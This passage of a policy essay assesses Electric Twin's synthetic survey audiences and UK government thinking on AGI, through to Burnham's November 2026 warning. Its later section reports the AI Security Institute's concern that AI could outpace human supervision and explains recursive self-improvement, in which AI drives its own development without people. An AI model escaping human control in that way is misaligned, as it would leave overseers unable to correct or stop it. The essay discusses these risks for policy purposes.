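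Electric Twin also reports a stricter measure, NDAM. According to a summary by neuroflash, a rival company, Electric Twin's tests gave 95.5% on 1-MAE and 92% on NDAM for 11,000 personas from the UK and US. When real people answered the same question twice, their answers matched at about 94% on NDAM. Traditional survey methods ranged from 93% to 97.5% on 1-MAE. These are Electric Twin's own figures, but if they are accurate, the product predicts averages about as well as an ordinary online survey, which would be a real achievement.

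### The company's comparison with human panels

The largest published test of Electric Twin is a study by Warner and Michael Muthukrishna, a professor of economic psychology. Lagonsin's *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (2026) reports that seven online sampling services gave 7,755 people in the UK the same questionnaire about personal finances, grocery shopping, social media and British military intervention in Ukraine. Electric Twin's predictions fell within the range of the human results on most questions.

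But the human results differed widely between services, by as much as 20 points on voting intention, so a simulated result could easily fall within that range. Weighting the samples by age, gender, education and past vote removed more than 80% of the differences, so falling within the range of the weighted figures would be a much harder test.

The human panels are also a fairly weak standard of comparison. All seven services were online opt-in samples, which people join or click into. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* bases the finding in its title on 29,937 interviews with American adults in 2021. Probability-based panels recruit people at random, as good official surveys do. Matching an opt-in panel is good enough for a marketing team that would otherwise buy one, but a government deciding on a national policy should want greater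 accuracy.

Warner's claim that the study had "independent oversight" is too strong. Electric Twin paid for the study, both authors hold shares in the company, and Muthukrishna is its scientific adviser, as Research Live's *Electric Twin raises $10m in funding round* reports. The researchers did register their plan in advance, and an outside polling firm ran the human fieldwork.

### What other researchers have found

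Early outside research on language models as survey respondents was encouraging. In 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early language model, the backgrounds of real participants in an American election survey and had it answer as each of them, a method they named "silicon sampling". *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) puts the correlations with the human data at 0.90 to 0.94. Elections are a favourable case, though, because an American's party usually predicts their vote.

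Later tests on other subjects had less favourable results. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared simulated Koreans with a large national survey of media use and found an average error of 14 to 19 points, which would be 81% to 86% on Electric Twin's scale. The errors were systematic, so simulating more people would not have reduced them. However, the personas were off-the-shelf, and Electric Twin's simulations ought to be more accurate because they use a client's own data.

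The Korean panel did have an advantage when there were very few real respondents, or none from a particular group. A government might most want help in these cases, since a survey of 1,000 people may include only a handful of young men in Wales. Partial pooling, a cheaper method, estimates a small group's answer by blending its few responses with the overall average, giving the average more weight when the group is smaller. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026), a preregistered follow-up, compared the two methods on eight yes-or-no questions about media use. Partial pooling gave better estimates, but it did not do better when the synthetic answers served as an extra input to a statistical model. A department with even a small survey should try the standard statistics first.

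Predicting individuals is harder still. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) describes the best-known success, a Stanford project that interviewed 1,052 people and built an AI agent to answer as each one. Toubia (2025) then reported 19 preregistered studies of "digital twins", models of particular people built from detailed data about them. The twins' answers were 75% accurate, but their correlation with the real people's answers was only about 0.2. If most people give similar answers, a twin that always gives the typical one will be close for almost everybody but won't predict how people differ. Simple personas based on age, sex and other basic facts were just as accurate as the detailed twins.

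This loss of variety matters because a policy can have mild support on average while a small minority hate it. Researchers at Prolific, a company that supplies human survey participants, showed how it happens by surveying 996 Americans and then simulating them, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Simulating each person from basic facts produced about three times as much error as asking the model to guess the overall percentages. If 60% of young renters favour a policy, a model that answers as one young renter after another may choose the most likely answer every time and report 100% support.

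In that example the model gets the size of the majority badly wrong but still picks the winning side, the reverse of the mistake with policies A and B. Prolific's team found the same pattern in their data, where the method that was worst at matching the percentages was among the best at naming the most popular answer. Asking each persona for probabilities instead of one answer cut the error by 35% to 48%. No method was as accurate as a second sample of real people. Prolific has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reaches a similar one. It recommends synthetic respondents for trying out question wording and comparing broad groups, but warns that matching averages is not enough to show how people within a group differ.

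Most policy questions are about what would change if the government did something, which is harder to predict than current opinion. The Korean researchers found that rewording a question changed the models' answers, but they had no human group for comparison, so they could not tell whether people's answers would have changed as much. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to estimate such effects with simulations. A researcher can adjust the model until its answers look human, which is fine for exploring ideas. They argue that a researcher who wants to confirm an effect should also collect some human data and use it to correct the simulation statistically.

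Cooper has claimed that synthetic audiences could become more accurate than asking people, because people often don't do what they say they will. Surveys do have this problem, but the accuracy scores Electric Twin has publicised measure how closely its predictions match survey answers, so a model with a perfect score would reproduce the same errors. To support Cooper's claim, the company would have to predict behaviour, such as how many people take up a grant, and publish the results.

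New events are probably the hardest to predict, and they were what worried Warner in 2020. He told Cullen that with Electric Twin the government could have tested ideas "in seconds" for the Prime Minister. But holding back 10% of an audience only tests whether a model can predict the answers of similar people at about the same time. A model could pass that test and still be wrong about how they would react to something that has never happened to them. In March 2020 nobody in Britain had lived through a national lockdown, so there were no British answers to learn from or check against. A synthetic audience might still have predicted the public's reaction better than the people in the room did, but ministers couldn't have known how far to trust it.

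### Use in government, and the ethics of simulating citizens

No government body is publicly known to use Electric Twin, which Warner blames on the difficulty of selling to Whitehall. The company's named customers are News UK and the mobile company Lebara. 10DS has its own tool for simulating policies. Warner suggests that the energy department could use synthetic audiences to look for a policy's side effects, and that the Treasury could use them to test measures in private. The Treasury would get only part of what it needs, because a model of the public does not predict what bond traders will do. It would also have to be sure that nobody at the supplier could read a draft Budget.

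Synthetic audiences are probably best used alongside the work of David Halpern's Behavioural Insights Team. Warner calls the team's use of experiments "incredibly valuable" but thinks policymakers can test too little without synthetic audiences. Officials could simulate 50 versions of a letter, discard the weakest and run a real trial on the best few. Warner likewise says in Kay-McClean that synthetic audiences are in most cases an additional tool and not a replacement.

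Critics of behavioural science in government already worry about manipulation. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute have warned that behavioural science could "diminish choice" if governments do not deal with the ethics from the start. Polling is expensive, which limits how many wordings a government can try, and simulation makes the problem worse by removing that limit. With unlimited free questions, a government could search for the phrase that makes an unpopular policy sound acceptable and leave the policy unchanged. It could equally use the same tool to find out why people dislike the policy and fix it. Claudio Novelli, who studied simulated focus groups for political parties, says in Tech Policy Press' *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* that whether they improve research is not a yes-or-no question.

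The other worry is that simulation will replace consultation. eWeek's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* describes the risk as "drift", in which officials come to rely on these systems because they are convenient. Tight budgets would also encourage this reliance. The models may also favour people who already leave a lot of data. I don't find the claim that the predictions are accurate a convincing answer to this.

 

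Even a perfect forecast of public opinion would not give anyone the chance to object, and officials often learn things from a consultation that they had not thought to ask about.

Electric Twin's main public response on ethics came in June 2026, when Simon Case joined its ethics board. Case was Cabinet Secretary, the UK's most senior civil servant, from 2020 to 2024. Warner says Case is valuable because he has experience of hard choices that were not "a hypothetical or textbook exercise". IT Brief UK's *Simon Case joins AI startup Electric Twin ethics board* (2026) calls the board independent and quotes Cooper's hope that Case will hold the company to account. But the role is advisory, and reports of the appointment mention no power to block a contract or publish a warning. Case also worked with both founders in Number 10, and he used the announcement to praise the product. The appointment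 would reassure the public more if the board published its advice.

Geoff Mulgan, who ran the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit under Tony Blair, proposes in *Knowledge Twins* (2026) that each department publish a "knowledge twin", a regularly updated account of what it believes its policies will cause and why. Outsiders could then challenge the reasoning, as economists already do with the government's tax and spending plans. This would not help the Treasury with a measure it has to keep secret. But once a department had announced a policy, it could publish its simulated results and the questions it had asked, so that anyone could see how good the predictions were.

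## AGI: what Warner has said and how seriously Whitehall has taken it

Ben Warner has made no known public statement about AGI. His witness statements deal with the pandemic, and in his July 2026 interview with Government Transformation Magazine he discussed AI at length without mentioning AGI. The published summary of his podcast interview, The Business of AI's *From No.10 to Next-Gen AI*, lists topics including synthetic audiences and Britain's opportunities in AI, but not AGI, though a summary could easily leave out a passing remark. His closest comment to a forecast is that more advanced tools will help people understand complex problems. He gave no date and said he would not have predicted the railways if he had lived in 18th-century England.

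Ben Warner's brother Marc is the one who has warned about AGI. In 2023 Marc told the BBC that governments might need to ban AGI systems, Silicon UK reported. He wanted strong rules on transparency and audit, and "sensible decisions" within six months to a year. The brothers are easy to mix up because news reports also call Marc a government adviser, as he sat on the government's AI Council. Faculty's *British rival to ChatGPT needed for the nation’s defence, says AI chief* is also about Marc's views, and mentions Ben as the brother who helped Number 10 with Covid.

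People who worry about AGI often believe that it may come soon, that it could be dangerous and that the state is unable to respond. These are separate claims. A minister might think AGI is decades away, for example, and still find Whitehall badly short of engineers. Warner's own words support attributing only the last claim to him, and he made it about technology in general.

### What Cummings and Phillips remember

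Two other people who worked in Number 10 under Boris Johnson have said much more about AGI. Dominic Cummings was interested in it before he worked there. His earlier blog post *On the referendum #31* discussed AGI safety and government procurement together, and argued that management is what limits governments' use of new technology. In *Snippets 10*, written around March 2023, he recalls wearing an OpenAI T-shirt to Number 10 in July 2019 to start people thinking about technology and politics. He adds that the data science team of 2020 was meant to help Number 10 deal with AI generally. Warner says the team was meant to make Number 10 an intelligent customer, which is compatible with Cummings's account but doesn't imply any concern about AGI.

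James Phillips, one of the "weirdos and misfits" around Cummings, recalls in The Spectator's *Mind games* (2023) that his team in Number 10 often spoke to researchers at AI companies. These researchers thought they were much closer to superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) than anyone was saying in public. Some were frightened because their systems did things they could not understand or predict. Phillips does not name the researchers or date the conversations.

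Both men were writing after they had left, and neither connects Warner with these worries, so their accounts don't show what he thought. Cummings is also an unreliable guide to what happened to 10DS. In a November 2024 conversation published by City Journal, he said that the Cabinet Office was dismantling the team, and that officials had given Keir Starmer, on his first day as Prime Minister, a document approving its destruction. But 10DS survived and was still recruiting in 2026.

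### From a passage in a strategy to Bletchley

The government had already said in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took seriously the long-term risk of AGI whose aims do not match people's. The passage was brief, and most of the document was about research, skills and business.

According to Cummings, Whitehall was still unable to act in early 2023. People had been briefing Number 10 for months, and some officials wanted to take the subject seriously but were stuck. He thought nothing much would happen unless the Prime Minister made AI a personal priority and found new money for it. He complained that the government's newly announced "world-leading" ambition might involve buying 3,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, when a serious goal would be about 30 times larger.

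Cummings thought Number 10 was unlikely to recover from this start, but it moved faster than he expected. By October 2023 Rishi Sunak's government had set up a £100 million AI taskforce, modelled on the one that had secured Covid vaccines. In November it hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the summit, focused on the most capable general-purpose models and left out powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The government also founded the AI Safety Institute that year, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute.

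Phillips welcomed the summit but saw two weaknesses in the plan. The first was that governments did not agree that AI was a big risk, whereas everyone had known what the Vaccine Taskforce was for. The second was that AI companies preferred to test their own models, with partners they chose, and only after building them. This gave outsiders no control and did nothing to slow the race. He wanted independent audits before each release, and suggested limiting the computing power companies could use for training. The institute has since given the government its own testers, which partly answers his complaint.

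### Millions against billions

Warner's remarks in July 2026 are relevant to whether efforts like these are large enough. He told Government Transformation Magazine that "very good people" were working on AI in government, and that one could support them while pushing for more ambition. He repeated something he had once been told, that "you don't jump a chasm in two leaps". He said that Google, Facebook and Microsoft were spending billions, and that if the government was spending millions, it should ask whether that was ambitious enough. He was talking about innovation and growth, so it would be a stretch to read this as a call to spend more on AI safety.

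The chasm image suits a project that is worth little until it is finished. Training a frontier model is close to that, since a government that spent half the money needed could end up with a model its own officials would not choose to use. Britain is a long way from being able to compete. The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026) reports that American companies were building data centres of five gigawatts each, while Britain's entire capacity in 2025 was 1.8 gigawatts. It also quotes the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, which concluded that the UK "cannot and should not" join the race to train frontier models and should concentrate on using AI well.

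But a government can prepare for AGI without training frontier models, and much of that work helps even when it is unfinished. The public is somewhat safer if the AI Security Institute tests four models instead of two, or if a hospital fixes half of its security flaws. This work also costs less than training frontier models. The latest Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AI companies need billions because they buy enormous numbers of chips to train and run their models. Testers need far fewer chips, so the government's lower spending doesn't show that it is unprepared.

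Some preparations do resemble a chasm, though. Keegan McBride, the lead author of the Tony Blair Institute's report, told The Spectator that a country wanting its own AI capability needs enough domestic computing power to keep its systems running if it loses access to foreign suppliers. That takes cheap energy and a lot of capital, and Britain is short of both. Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, reports a similar warning from the government's science advisers, who fear that the country could become just a "high-value AI customer".

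Money may not be the main constraint. In February 2026 the government had not yet invested any of its £500 million fund for British AI start-ups. If officials struggle to spend the money they have, a much larger budget will not help them much. This supports Warner's older argument about expertise and procurement more than his comparison of budgets.

### Burnham's "tipping point"

AI gained status in Whitehall when Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026. The post of AI minister, previously a junior job, was raised to cabinet level (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*). The new government did not sound alarmed at first. In October the AI minister complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and asked for a middle ground between that and "boomerism" (Politics Home, 2026, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial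 Intelligence, Says AI Minister*).

Burnham's tone was very different by 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He was relying on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports their main conclusion, that AI could improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it unless something changes. They said they were "highly uncertain" about this, but were firmer that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

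The directors were worried about recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains that AI companies already use AI agents to write code and run experiments, although people still set the priorities and judge the results. More capable AI can do more of this research, which produces still more capable AI. Recursive self-improvement is the point at which this cycle no longer needs people.

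The last step matters because any work left to people limits how fast progress can be. If AI did 80% of the work of building a new model instantly and people did the other 20% at their usual speed, progress would be five times as fast, and improving the AI could not make it any faster until people handed over more of their share. Handing over everything would remove that limit, though experiments would still take time and chips. The institute says progress could slow down as well as speed up.

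This danger does not require full AGI, because a system could be excellent at AI research and still be worse than people at many other jobs. In 2023 Cummings made a related argument, that experts might never agree on whether a system counted as AGI and that governments should watch for dangerous capabilities regardless.

Burnham responded by setting up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promising to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and he wants independent experts to check how developers manage the risks. Phillips had asked for something close to these independent checks three years earlier.

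So far, much of this depends on the companies' cooperation. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose duties on essential services, data centres and IT providers, including reporting serious attacks within 24 hours, but it does not regulate how companies train their models. A letter published by UK Parliament had already asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

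### Emergency or steady reform

Harry Law, a former Google DeepMind researcher, argued in a blog post that a government that really believed AGI would arrive this decade would treat it "like a national emergency". The Spectator quoted him in February 2026 and found "little sense of urgency" in government, even though Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary, had predicted AGI before the 2029 election.

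Law's test is fair, but a government can fail it for two reasons. Ministers may not believe the forecasts, or they may believe them but be unable to get Whitehall to act. Cummings thinks some officials were in the second position in 2023. Better evidence about AI might persuade a sceptical minister, but it would do little to help one who is already convinced and has no engineers.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They therefore favour reforming institutions and making society more resilient. There is some support for their argument in the NHS, where the government recommended AI tools that transcribe doctors'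 appointments and NHS England then told GPs not to use them because they needed more testing.

Their argument is more convincing about the benefits of AI than about attacks, because a criminal can use a new tool the same day, while a hospital has to approve it before patients can benefit. In late November a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. He also told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Kapoor and his co-authors could reply that this is why they want resilience, and stronger cyber defences make sense on either view.

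The case for an emergency is that gradual reform may come too late. Cummings compares 2022 with February and March 2020, when people talking to the right experts could see what was coming while politicians carried on as normal. The comparison is a useful warning about slow institutions, but it makes AI sound more predictable than it is. In 2020, a simple calculation from a few known numbers could show that hospitals would be overwhelmed. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, and even the officials who alarmed Burnham stressed their uncertainty.

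The disagreement matters most for measures that would do harm if the alarm proved false, such as a legal power to stop a company from training a dangerous model. Parliament would have to create that power before anyone knew whether the country needed it, and Burnham's announcement of 30 November did not include it.
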